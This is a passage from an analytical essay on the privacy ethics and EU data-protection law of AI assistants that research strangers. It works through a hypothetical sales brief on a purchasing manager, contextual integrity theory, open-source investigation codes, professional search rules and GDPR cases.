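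The comparison shows that something has changed, but showing that the change is bad takes a further argument. Online court records also let a tenant find out whether a landlord keeps deposits, which may well be an improvement by Nissenbaum's test. She has refuted the inference that if anyone can open a record, nobody can complain. Surveys suggest that many people have expectations about how others use public records.

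### When nobody stated the fact

Nissenbaum compares inferences, such as the one that Okafor is short of money, to a food chain, because higher-order facts are derived from lower-order ones. Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers accepted that the shop knew what they had bought, but they were shocked that it knew about the pregnancies.

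Companies usually reason that if they obtained purchase records fairly, they may use whatever they infer from them. Nissenbaum replies that pregnancy is a different type of information from vitamins and toiletries, so the norms for shopping lists don't cover it. The divorce record and the home address also have their own norms, but these don't cover a guess about Okafor's bank balance. Nobody sent that guess to anyone, so there is no customary flow to compare it with. The table therefore uses the norm for personal finances, the nearest familiar type. This fits her argument that the existing restrictions on a piece of information still apply when someone learns it in a new way.

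Some inferences don't fit any familiar type of information whose norms could be applied to them. For example, data brokers have invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth in the countryside. The personality types that Humantic AI assigns to buyers are a milder case, because people have always judged each other's characters, though not by running software over their emails. Nissenbaum would treat invented categories like natural ones, because both single people out for different treatment. That is a reason to think invented categories need a norm, but it doesn't settle what the norm should be.

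She also suggests that restrictions on sensitive information might extend to the data that reveals it, so that shops would have to treat vitamin purchases more carefully. Taken far enough, this would put Okafor's cycling photographs off limits to protect a forum post he may not have written. A narrower rule seems more sensible, one that lets the assistant look at the photographs but not use them to unmask a patient.

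### What the assistant goes looking for

Most work that applies the theory to AI agents begins after the agent has the information. In *Capable but Careless*, for example, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave agents a simulated user's messages, calendar and shopping list, and tasks such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. They assessed only what the agent disclosed, and an agent failed if it included the user's personal items as well.

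Maya's assistant starts with almost no information, and much of what could go wrong happens while it searches. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this problem. It treats over-retrieval as a separate failure, in which an assistant fetches whatever is relevant to a query, whether or not the person asking may see it. It proposes a gate between the model and an organisation's documents that lets through only what the requester's role allows. Someone must first label each document and record who may read it, and nobody has done that for the open web.

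Nissenbaum meant her theory to cover collection. Her 2004 article applies it to gathering information, and *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) calls for norms on what websites may collect as well as on whom they may share it with. But a flow of information runs from one party to another, and it isn't obvious that an assistant counts as a party. A divorce record that the assistant reads but leaves out of the brief has reached nobody if the assistant is more like Maya's browser, but it has reached a new recipient if the assistant is more like an aide. In practice, the browser comparison is a little too generous, because the assistant's searches pass through other companies and the user may be able to open a history of what it did.

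A limit on collection also has to work before the assistant knows what it will find. The assistant can decline to search for Okafor's name together with "divorce", and it can avoid data brokers, since what they do is well known. It can't tell whether a forum post describes an illness without reading it, but it can then stop instead of checking the writer's other posts against what it knows about Okafor.

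### Whose norms?

Nissenbaum favours established norms because she thinks they reflect a settled compromise among many interests. She concedes that critics may call this naive, since some customs survive only because they suit the powerful. One of her examples is the custom of not asking coworkers about their salaries. It avoids some awkwardness, but it also helps an employer who pays people unequally for the same work. She answers that the second stage applies to old norms as well as new flows of information, and so can expose "the tyranny of convention".

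This is a fair answer if someone thinks to ask the question. Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis built on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. For example, phone books used to print home addresses, and most people hardly minded, but a woman hiding from a violent former husband would mind a great deal.

Diamantis, a law professor, worries most about which way norms drift. He expects that if courts adopted the theory, a company that lost a case would change its practice slightly and try again. If it won, judges could treat the practice as part of the background when deciding the next case. Norms for sales research could drift the same way without any court rulings. Once enough buyers expect sellers to arrive with a personality profile, the profile will match the established norm, even though nobody decided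 that it should.

He also thinks the second stage gives too little guidance. Nissenbaum doesn't rank the values to consider, which include freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and the pursuit of wealth. Even the setting is open to dispute. She has compared using a search engine to research in a library, but Diamantis expects Google would prefer to call its users consumers. James Rule, another critic he cites, doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, warns that someone with bad intentions could manipulate the evaluation.

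Okafor's case partly supports the critics. Reasonable people could disagree about the cycling, and perhaps about the divorce. It is much harder to argue that a patient forum exists partly to inform software vendors. The theory seems to settle the clear cases and leave the unclear ones to whoever applies it. Diamantis had neutral judges in mind, but a company that sells assistants to people like Maya is not neutral.

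Some of the harm to Okafor may not be a privacy matter. If the forum post isn't his, what the brief does to him is ordinarily called defamation or careless misstatement. Lisa Austin, whom Diamantis also cites, objected years ago that a general focus on contextual norms may blur such distinctions.

Diamantis complains that the theory's supporters have hardly engaged with their critics. When he searched the work of Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors in September 2025, he found only one paper that acknowledged a critic's argument. He does not offer a replacement, however, and admits that every other available theory may be worse.

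### When there is no norm yet

The theory favors existing customs, and people have had little time to form customs about AI assistants that research strangers. This conservatism may be a poor guide when technology raises new kinds of moral question, as van de Poel argued in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (2022).

One way around this is to find an older practice that resembles the new one, as Nissenbaum did when she compared search engines to libraries. But Maya's assistant resembles too many older roles, and the choice of comparison largely determines the verdict. A librarian helps almost anyone without asking why. A private detective works for a client but in many places needs a licence. Under the loyalty view, the assistant is like a personal aide.

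By 2019 Nissenbaum had come to accept that many new practices have no reasonable precursor. In those cases, she says, an evaluator can map the flow of information and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. This allows the theory to be applied to AI, but without an established norm to rely on, people have to argue these cases from first principles.

### Applying the theory to language models

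Researchers who work on privacy in language models have eagerly adopted contextual integrity. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that this work mostly leaves out the parts that make it a theory of privacy. They checked nine projects against four tenets: that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, that appropriate flows follow norms, that describing a flow takes all five parameters, and that an evaluation must test whether the norms themselves are legitimate. Seven projects used all five parameters, but only one used the theory's definition of privacy. None relied on actual norms or mentioned testing whether the norms were legitimate.

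The projects used substitutes instead. Some took the law as their standard, but photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Others asked people what they found appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reply that preferences are only a starting point, since patients may dislike disease reporting that serves everyone's health. One project treated information as private if it was irrelevant to the user's task. That rule would not protect Okafor, because Maya asked for everything, which makes everything relevant.

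Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that a developer may borrow the five parameters to check compliance with a law, or to stop an assistant from oversharing, as long as the developer doesn't claim to have protected privacy in Nissenbaum's sense. They want academics, officials and industry to deliberate about what the norms are, and to examine each new kind of information flow on its merits. An assistant can't arrange that when a user gives it Okafor's name, so people have to do most of the thinking beforehand.

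Thornton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They point out that the theory offers a way to judge a flow of information against a norm but doesn't supply the norm, and they want an accountable person or institution to write it. They also count blocking a permitted flow as a breach. A developer therefore can't avoid breaches by having the assistant refuse to research people. An assistant that kept Okafor's conference talk from Maya would also breach the norms of his trade.

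## The view that the research itself must follow professional rules

Some people who research others for a living have already written norms of this kind. War crimes investigators, journalists and fact-checkers now do much of their work with videos, posts and public databases, and they have found that a careless search can hurt people even when every page is public. They think anyone may use open sources, but that those who do have duties about how they search. Maya's assistant could therefore wrong Okafor by how it searches, before it starts writing the brief.

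The most detailed code is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers investigations of international crimes and human rights violations. A shorter code is *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), where OSINT stands for open-source intelligence. According to DFRLab's *Enhancing Investigations with the ObSINT Guidelines* (2024), its creators came from several organisations in the field, including EU DisinfoLab, OpenFacto and DFRLab.

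### How much to take

OHCHR defines open-source information as anything that a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. The forum post qualifies, and so does Okafor's home address, because anyone can buy it from the data broker. Investigators must still consider how much privacy a person reasonably expects in a particular online space.

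Investigators must also respect necessity and proportionality. They should collect an item only if they can state a purpose for it, the purpose requires it, and the collection is proportionate to that purpose. A tribunal trying to establish who commanded a militia could justify reading years of posts by the militia's members. Maya's goal of selling scheduling software justifies reading the staff page and watching the conference talk, but not much else.

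War crimes investigators sometimes have good reason to save more than they need, because a platform may delete a violent video before anyone can use it in court. Maya isn't preparing for a trial, so that reason doesn't apply to her.

OHCHR uses "collection" more narrowly than most privacy scholars do, to mean taking possession of material, for instance with a screenshot or a download. Before collecting an item, the investigator makes a preliminary assessment of whether it is relevant and reliable. A human can glance at a page, decide it is irrelevant and move on. The distinction between assessing and collecting is less useful for an assistant, because any page it opens becomes part of the text it is working from and may stay in the session's history. It would have to make more of these assessments from the titles and short extracts in the search results, before opening any pages.

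### Records and care for others

Under both codes, researchers should keep a record of their work. The Berkeley Protocol's version should include the research question, the known facts, the assumptions and the searches that led to relevant material, but investigators don't have to log every result. Maya could see from an assistant's log that only a shared hobby and a similar job connected Okafor to the forum post. But a log that pairs his name with an illness is also a record about him, so the assistant should keep only the parts that show how it reached the findings it uses.

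OHCHR also wants investigators to consider the physical, psychological, financial and reputational harm their work could do. It wants them to protect people including witnesses, bystanders and even alleged perpetrators. If investigators owe some care to a suspected war criminal, Maya's assistant owes at least as much to a purchasing manager who isn't suspected of anything. *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* adds that an investigation can harm people's dignity by drawing attention to sensitive information about them.

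One of OHCHR's rules would be too strict for a sales brief, because a brief on Okafor has to name him. The rule allows personally identifiable information in an analytical report only if the people concerned have consented and the information serves a direct investigative purpose. Read literally, it would stop an investigator from naming a suspect who objected, so the drafters presumably had witnesses and victims in mind.

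### Looking and making contact

Under both codes, a researcher may use a false name to read a public page but not to talk their way into a closed group. OHCHR lets investigators browse under a virtual identity because they could be in danger if their targets knew who was watching. They may not use that identity to reach restricted content or question anyone. The *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* also allow invented accounts for the researcher's security but rule out collecting data by deception.

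Asking someone an honest question also falls outside open-source research, because the answer doesn't come from a public source, but that doesn't make it wrong. Maya could ask Okafor what he would like to cover on Thursday, and his answer would probably be more useful than his social media account.

The distinction is harder to apply when an assistant logs in as its user. OHCHR treats a page behind a login as open if anyone may register and the visitor doesn't bypass privacy controls. If the assistant signs in to a professional network as Maya and reads what every member can see, it is still only looking.

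An assistant is no longer doing open-source research if it uses something it can see only because of who Maya is. Suppose Okafor had limited some photographs to friends of friends, and Maya knew one of his cycling companions. She could see the photographs, but the public could not. If the patient forum asked new members to confirm that they had the illness, an assistant that falsely ticked the box would be using a pretext. If Maya had the illness and already belonged to the forum, the assistant would not have to make a false statement, but it would be using other patients' trust in her to help with a sale.

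Logging in as Maya also means that the assistant does everything in her name. A connection request takes one click to send, and Okafor would assume that Maya had sent it. A sensible rule is that the assistant may use her account to read but may not follow anyone, join a group or send a message unless she has asked for that contact and it goes out honestly in her name.

The platform may object even if the assistant only reads. Koebler (2026), in *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta*, quotes a man who says that Meta shut down his accounts because it had detected his AI agent. OHCHR warns that breaking a platform's terms is a breach of contract and that the usual penalty is loss of access. It also tells investigators to keep personal accounts out of their professional work, mainly for their own security.

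### Lawyers, clinicians and employers

Of the three professions, American lawyers have the clearest rule, which covers research on jurors. The American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded in *Lawyer Reviewing Jurors’ Internet Presence* (2014) that lawyers may view whatever a juror has made public, unless a law or court order restricts this. They may not request access to anything else, "either personally or through another". The committee compared viewing a public page to driving down the juror's street, and requesting access to stopping the car and asking to look inside the house. The ban on asking through someone else would presumably cover requests sent by an AI assistant.

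The rule is strict because lawyers may not communicate privately with jurors. The committee cites more relaxed advice about witnesses from the New Hampshire bar, which lets lawyers request access to a witness's private pages if they identify themselves and disclose their involvement in the case. Maya's position is closer to that of a lawyer contacting a witness, since sellers contact buyers all the time. She may ask Okafor to connect with her, but she may not pretend to be a fellow cyclist.

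Bar associations disagree about whether a lawyer is communicating with a juror when a social network tells the juror that the lawyer viewed their profile. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers may look at what jurors post online*, LinkedIn was then the only social network that sent these notices automatically. New York City's bar association considered such a notice a prohibited communication if the lawyer knew that viewing the page would trigger it. The American Bar Association's committee disagreed because the network, not the lawyer, sends the notice, much as a neighbour might tell the juror they had seen the lawyer's car. Okafor would probably welcome a notice, because otherwise he might never learn that anyone had looked him up.

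Lawyers must also have a proper purpose for searching a juror's pages, and may not do it to embarrass or burden the juror. Sometimes they have a duty to search, and the committee cites a Missouri case that requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether potential jurors have been involved in lawsuits. Lawyers don't have to tell individual jurors about the research, but the committee suggests that judges consider telling all jurors at orientation that it may happen.

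According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Selection 2.0*, one court feared that such research would help lawyers make "improper personal appeals" to individual jurors. A sales assistant that suggests icebreakers helps with roughly the same kind of appeal. Like a juror, Okafor is supposed to choose on the merits, although few people would object to a minute's talk about cycling before the meeting.

Clinicians have much less guidance. Ashby, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *Should psychiatrists ‘Google’ their patients?*, found that regulators had avoided the question in much of what they published. Many clinicians search anyway. In the survey *Do Therapists Google Their Patients?*, 82 of 207 psychotherapists (39.6%) had looked for information about patients online. Of these, 62 had done so without permission, 17 often or always got permission, and three searched only together with the patient.

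*Patient-targeted Googling and social media* reports a 2016 survey of 54 senior medical students in Dunedin, New Zealand. Nine of them had searched for a patient, and 34 of the other 45 said they never would. The students' lower rate of searching doesn't show that they are more scrupulous than practising therapists, because they have treated far fewer people.

Such a search could be acceptable if it serves the patient's care. A psychiatrist who can't reach a patient in danger has a much better reason to search than one who is curious about a patient's holiday. The argument for telling the person is also stronger for patients than for jurors, because clinicians can ask their patients directly and treatment depends on trust. Outside emergencies, therapists seem to have little reason to search in secret.

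Hiring has less of a shared code, because managers in every line of work do it and most don't answer to a professional body for how they hire. The law sets some rules. In the United States, for example, employers must get an applicant's written permission before buying a background report from an outside company. Beyond the law, a fair test is whether the search concerns the job. An employer may reasonably check a qualification or read an applicant's published work, but not look into the applicant's marriage.

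A manager who has seen something irrelevant can't easily forget it. One remedy is to give the search to someone who has no say in the decision and who passes on only what concerns the job. An assistant could do the same for Maya, so that she never sees the forum post.

Employers also have good reason to tell applicants about the search. Someone may be turned down for a job because of another person's criminal record, and only the applicant is likely to spot the mistake. Mentioning the search in the job advertisement takes little effort.

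By these standards, Maya probably doesn't have to tell Okafor that she looked up his job history. If the brief contained something that could damage him, such as an allegation of kickbacks, she should give him a chance to answer it before acting on it.

### Getting the right person

In April 2013, after two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, thousands of people gathered on Reddit to work out who had planted them. The FBI released photographs of two suspects. Early the next morning, according to WWNO (2013), someone posted a picture of one suspect beside one of Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Users speculated that he was the younger bomber. Within hours, a Twitter user falsely claimed to have heard Tripathi's name on a police scanner, and the rumour spread to a television news anchor. Media outlets also misidentified him, according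 to KPBS's *How Social Media Smeared A Missing Student As A Terrorism Suspect* (2016).

Tripathi had nothing to do with the bombing and had died a month before it, but his family didn't know he was dead and were still looking for him. Strangers left angry messages on the page the family had set up for the search. According to WGBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013), the media siege ended after three hours, when police named the real suspects. His sister spoke of "the costs of rash actions on fragile human beings".

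The people who searched for the bombers lost very little by being wrong about Tripathi. They could move on to the next name, while his family had to live with what had happened. Because a mistake may harm someone other than the client, a researcher doesn't owe verification only to the client, and the client can't waive it. Maya therefore can't excuse her assistant from checking facts about Okafor by saying that a quick brief will do.

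A shared name alone can cause this kind of harm. *He shares a name with a Cornell rape suspect* (Wallack, Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) describes an engineering student at the University of Pennsylvania who had never attended Cornell but received threats because he had the same first and last name as a man accused in a lawsuit. The Straits Times' *Online ‘witch hunt’ sweeps up Asians misidentified as Cornell rape accused* (2026) reports that an Indonesian man also had to deny any involvement.

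Usernames are no safer as identifiers. TechSpot's *A missing underscore in a username sent an innocent man to prison* (2026) describes a Canadian case in which a one-character error in an investigation led to a man's conviction and a year and a half in prison.

OHCHR asks investigators to check an item's source, file and content, and to look for corroboration elsewhere. It urges special caution in identifying people by their features, because untrained observers often get this wrong. The author's identity isn't essential in much of its work, since a video of an air strike can be genuine whoever filmed it, but it is the main thing in doubt with the patient forum.

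To settle whether the writer is Okafor, the assistant would have to read more of the writer's posts, which would intrude further on a patient, whoever that patient is. The duty to verify therefore conflicts with the duty to collect no more than necessary. The best way to resolve this is to ask first whether the fact is relevant. Here it isn't, so the assistant should leave the question open.

### The rules applied to the Okafor brief

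These duties suggest five steps for Maya's assistant:

1. Fix the question first. A request for everything gives the assistant no way of knowing when to stop. It could ask Maya what the meeting is for, or propose a question such as what the hospital needs from scheduling software and how Okafor compares bids.
2. Search no further than the question requires. The staff page, the talk and the hospital's own announcements should be enough. If Maya has reason to worry about kickbacks, that is a second question, and the assistant can look for lawsuits involving suppliers without opening the divorce file.
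3. Confirm identity separately for each page. His name and employer connect Okafor to the staff page, and the conference programme may do the same for the talk. A similar face or a shared hobby isn't enough.
4. Mark confidence next to each finding, along with its source and date. If the doubt is in the same sentence as the claim, a later summary is less likely to lose it.
5. Drop what is irrelevant, including from any saved notes. Adding "low confidence" to a guess about Okafor's health doesn't make it harmless, because Maya will still have read it.

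The brief would then contain his job history and the talk. The assistant would probably leave out the cycling too, since Maya can sell software without knowing about it, although it might keep one line if she had asked for help with small talk. The professional rules are a little stricter here than contextual integrity. They could be more permissive for a different purpose. A journalist investigating bribery in hospital purchasing, for example, might have good grounds to examine Okafor's house and debts.

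The *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* recommend stating what was in and out of scope, which is a reasonable answer to the loyalty view's complaint about silent omissions. The assistant could tell Maya that the brief covers only Okafor's professional life. It shouldn't list what it left out, because saying that it had omitted a health matter would reveal that there was one.

### Rules for a trained investigator

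Nobody wrote these codes for sellers like Maya. OHCHR expects investigators to have proper training. The *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* are mainly for public-interest work that the public will see, though they suggest some parts may help with private client work. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) argues that even journalists need a protocol of their own. Maya, who has a sales meeting on Thursday, is even further from the intended reader, and it would be absurd to ask her for a written risk assessment and a peer review before every sales call.

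Maya can ignore some of the rules. Investigators record who has handled a file and how, so that a court will trust it, and her brief isn't going to court. But she should be able to look at less of Okafor's private life than a reporter exposing a corrupt official could look at of the official's, because the reporter's public purpose justifies more intrusion. She still has a duty to be accurate, since a false claim that Okafor is ill could hurt him whether it sits in a tribunal's archive or in a sales team's shared folder.

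Maya has given the job to software that can follow every lead, so its research is closer to a professional's than to the casual searches people do all the time, which follow no protocol and mostly do no harm. The codes also suit the assistant better than they suit Maya in one respect, because keeping a log and citing a source for each claim would be tedious for her but takes the assistant almost no effort.

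The professional rules on accountability suit an assistant less well. OHCHR expects investigators to be ready to explain their methods, possibly in court, and to correct their errors or report them to someone who can limit the damage. An assistant can produce a log, but no professional body can discipline the assistant. Maya is responsible for what she does with the brief, but she has no training in this work and may never open the log.

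Written rules don't achieve much if nobody enforces them. According to The World (2016), Reddit had banned personal information years before the Boston bombing because attempts to identify people often led to innocent people. The forum looking for the bombers also had a rule against naming suspects without evidence, yet its moderators left up the post about Tripathi. A juror who receives a friend request from a lawyer can tell the judge. Okafor has nobody comparable to complain to, and he doesn't know the brief exists.

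## The view that the researched person holds legal rights

If Okafor lives in the European Union, he can complain about an assistant's research to a regulator, though not to a professional body. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people rights over information about them and places duties on whoever uses it. Under the GDPR, Okafor's job history is personal data even though the hospital published it, and so is the guess that he is short of money.

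The GDPR applies to "processing", which includes retrieving and consulting data as well as storing and disclosing them. An assistant that opened the divorce record but left it out of the brief would still have processed it, so the law covers a case that contextual integrity doesn't clearly resolve.

If Maya, her employer and Okafor are all in the EU, a lawyer would first ask whether the GDPR applies to Maya's search.

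### Private searches

The GDPR exempts people who use data in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. The EU's top court has read this exemption narrowly. The main cases concern a directive from 1995, but the GDPR kept the exemption's wording.

In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had made web pages about her fellow volunteers. The pages were mildly humorous, and one mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The court held that publishing to an unlimited audience was not a household activity, and that the reference to the foot injury was health data.

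František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held in 2014 that a camera covering public space falls outside the exemption, but added that protecting one's home and family can be a legitimate reason to film.

The closest case to Maya's is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-25/17 Tietosuojavaltuutettu v Jehovan todistajat* (2018). Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on strangers they had visited at home, recording details such as their names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. They used the notes as a memory aid for the next visit, without the strangers' knowledge. The court held that this was not a household activity, because preaching reaches beyond the preacher's private life.

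Like the Witnesses' notes, a sales brief records information about a stranger for a visit, without the stranger's knowledge. Maya's purpose is commercial, so the exemption doesn't cover her. The Witnesses wrote their notes by hand, so the court also had to decide whether the notes formed an organised filing system. That question doesn't arise for an assistant, because the GDPR covers automated processing whether or not anyone files the result.

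A woman who looks up a man before a first date has a much stronger claim to the household exemption. Her search concerns her own private life, and she will probably keep the results to herself or tell a friend. She could lose the exemption by posting what she found to a large online group, as Lindqvist did with her web pages. *Ryneš* leaves some doubt about whether the search itself is exempt, since it is also directed outward at someone else, but it would be strange to treat a worried person as a data controller for looking up a date.

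### Who the controller is

The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and most of the GDPR's duties fall on it. Maya is the controller if she works alone, but if she is preparing for a meeting as part of her job, the controller is normally her employer.

Her employer can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant of her research. In the Finnish case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the religious community was a controller jointly with its preachers because it organised, coordinated and encouraged their work. The community could be a controller without having seen the notes or given written instructions about them. An employer that buys an assistant for its sales team and encourages the team to research buyers with it would have trouble arguing that the seller alone was responsible for each brief.

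The assistant's provider usually claims a smaller role. Under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, a business customer is the controller of the personal data it handles through Claude, and Anthropic is only a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. For private users, Anthropic describes itself as a controller. The GDPR's household exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the tools for household activities, so the provider would keep its duties even if the user had none.

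Contracts of this kind carry some weight, but the facts decide who the controller is. The controller normally chooses which data to collect. If Maya types one line and the assistant decides by itself to check for a divorce, it is unclear who made that choice. Her employer never thought of it, and the provider trained the assistant without knowing about Okafor. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. That report was an early look at the technology rather than formal guidance, and it gives little detail on how a customer and a provider should divide the responsibility.

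Maya's employer is probably responsible for the brief, since it wanted the research and will use it. The provider may be responsible too if it designed the product to look into people's private lives by default.

### Whether there is a legitimate interest

A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data. Okafor hasn't consented, and the contract Maya hopes to sign is with his hospital. Her employer would therefore have to rely on its "legitimate interests", which involves a three-step test.

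1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It must be real and lawful. Selling software qualifies. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the EU's top court accepted that a purely commercial interest can count.
2. **Is the processing necessary?** The employer can't rely on this basis if it could achieve the same thing about as well with less intrusion. This works much like the necessity rule for investigators, so the staff page and the conference talk pass but a request for "everything" doesn't.
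3. **Do his interests outweigh the employer's?** This depends on how much the research could hurt him and on whether he would reasonably expect it. A purchasing manager expects sellers to know his job title. He has much less reason to expect them to know about his marriage.

At the third step, Maya's employer might argue that each fact is harmless and already public. The main authority against this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* (2014). Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about an auction of his property to recover debts. Although the newspaper had published the notices lawfully, the court held that Google was a controller in its own right and that he could ask it to remove the links from the results for his name.

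The court reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of that person, a "more or less detailed profile" that may touch many parts of their private life. Without the search engine, connecting those facts would have been impossible or very difficult. An assistant goes further than the search engine did in 2014, because it reads the pages and writes the profile itself.

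Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2017) criticize the judgment in their paper *Google Spain v. González*. They ask whether the court forgot about freedom of expression, since other people have an interest in finding lawful information. They note that people routinely search for someone's name before reading their job application, going on a first date with them or doing business with them. These can all be good reasons to search, so the balance has to depend on who is searching and why.

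Delisting also protects people less against an assistant than it did against a search engine. It affects only searches on the person's name. If Google stopped showing the divorce record to people who searched for "Daniel Okafor", an assistant could still find it by searching for his employer's name and his town, or by using a different search engine.

### Whether Okafor must be told

When a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to inform that person. Maya's employer would have to give Okafor its name and contact details, its purpose and legal basis, the categories of data, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. It would also have to name its source, say whether the source was public, and explain his rights to see and correct the data, to object, and to complain to a regulator.

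The controller must give this notice within a reasonable time and at most within a month. If it uses the data to communicate with the person or discloses the data to another recipient before then, the notice is due when it first does so. Maya and Okafor have never spoken, so the notice is due by Thursday's meeting at the latest. If her employer passed the brief to a partner company before the meeting, the notice would be due when it did so.

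Article 14 has exceptions, but they don't fit this case well. One applies when the person already has the information, which Okafor doesn't. Another applies when giving notice would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but Maya will be meeting him in person. A third applies when notice would seriously impair the purpose of the research, which might cover an investigation into kickbacks but not an ordinary sales pitch. According to a recital (an explanatory passage in the GDPR) that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, general information is enough if the controller can't identify the origin of the data because it used various sources. That would be hard to claim for an assistant that keeps a log of the pages it opened.

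Courts have enforced this duty. When a lawyer applied for a job at a German university, the university searched for him online. It found that a court had convicted him of attempted fraud, in a judgment that was not yet final, and rejected him without telling him what it had found. In June 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court upheld an award of €1,000 to him. According to Orrick's *Navigating Employee Privacy* (2025), the court agreed that the university had reduced him to a mere object of data processing and taken away his control over his data. The court awarded him nothing for losing the job, because the university had good reason to doubt his suitability.

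Three law firms agree that the university should have told the applicant about its search, but they disagree about what else the judgment means. Orrick reports that the court also found no valid legal basis for collecting the criminal-case data, and advises employers against searching for every applicant. Härting reads the judgment as allowing such searches in principle, as long as the employer tells the applicant. Görg's *Background checks during the application process* takes a middle position, that a search is lawful if the employer had a specific reason for it.

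Unlike the applicant, Okafor hasn't applied for anything, and Maya has no power over his career. But he has just as little opportunity to correct a mistake, and Görg ties the compensation to the applicant's inability to comment on what the employer had found.

The notice would also let Okafor use his other rights, because he can't object to research he doesn't know about. If preparing a sales pitch counts as direct marketing, which it may well do, he can object at any time and Maya's employer must stop, however good its reasons are.

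### Health data and sensitive inferences

The GDPR generally prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. A controller with a legitimate interest in using such data must also satisfy one of a list of exceptions. Maya's employer could realistically argue for only one, which covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

The exception shouldn't apply, although the argument for it has some basis because anyone can read the patient forum. The EU's top court has held that people must have clearly chosen to make the information public, for instance through their privacy settings. Whoever wrote the forum post chose a pseudonym. If it was Okafor, he made the illness public under a username without revealing that he was the person who had it. The assistant would reveal that by linking the post to his social media account.

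Saying that the illness was only a guess wouldn't help Maya's employer, because the court has repeatedly treated inferences as sensitive data. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests in Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an order for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy is health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. It has also held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct.

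Under these rulings, the assistant breaks the law by telling Maya that Okafor probably has the illness, even if he is healthy. The Lithuanian case could also apply to his divorce record, which names his former spouse.

The law protects the guess about money much less. Finances are not on the list of sensitive data, so the employer would only have to pass the ordinary test of legitimate interest. The employer should fail, but it carries out the test itself and may be lenient. This is a weakness in the law, because Okafor is a purchasing manager, and the belief that he needs money could damage his career more than the belief that he is ill.

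### False statements about real people

Controllers must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. How this duty applies to an AI model is still disputed. In the best-known case, a Norwegian man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence.

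The Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. noyb (2025) points out that the false story contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. These details made the story more dangerous, since a reader who knew him would have recognised him. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* quotes his fear that people think "there is no smoke without fire".

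The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the statement and adjust its model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also suggests a fine. OpenAI warns its users that answers may be wrong, which noyb sees as an admission that the company can't comply with the accuracy rule. OpenAI's answer to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth supports this view. According to heise online, the company explained that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data.

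In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb's case page still listed it as pending, with Ireland's regulator now in charge. noyb had argued in the complaint against the Irish regulator handling the case, calling OpenAI's Dublin office "probably just a pro forma office". noyb's page for its earlier accuracy complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, showed that case still open 19 months after filing.

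ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. Web search wouldn't solve the problem in Okafor's case, because the assistant found the forum post by searching the web. Marking the link between him and the post as uncertain would make the brief more accurate, since it would correctly record a guess, but it wouldn't make the guess about his health lawful.

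Holmen also found the mistake himself by asking about his own name. If Okafor asked his own assistant the same question, he might get a very different answer from Maya's, and her brief would still be in her company's shared folder.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a leaked early draft would have given special protection only to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact. This would have helped companies in the position of Maya's employer, because a conclusion about Okafor's health that an assistant pieced together from a hobby and a job would probably have lost that protection. The Commission dropped this change before it published the proposal, according to Mondaq.

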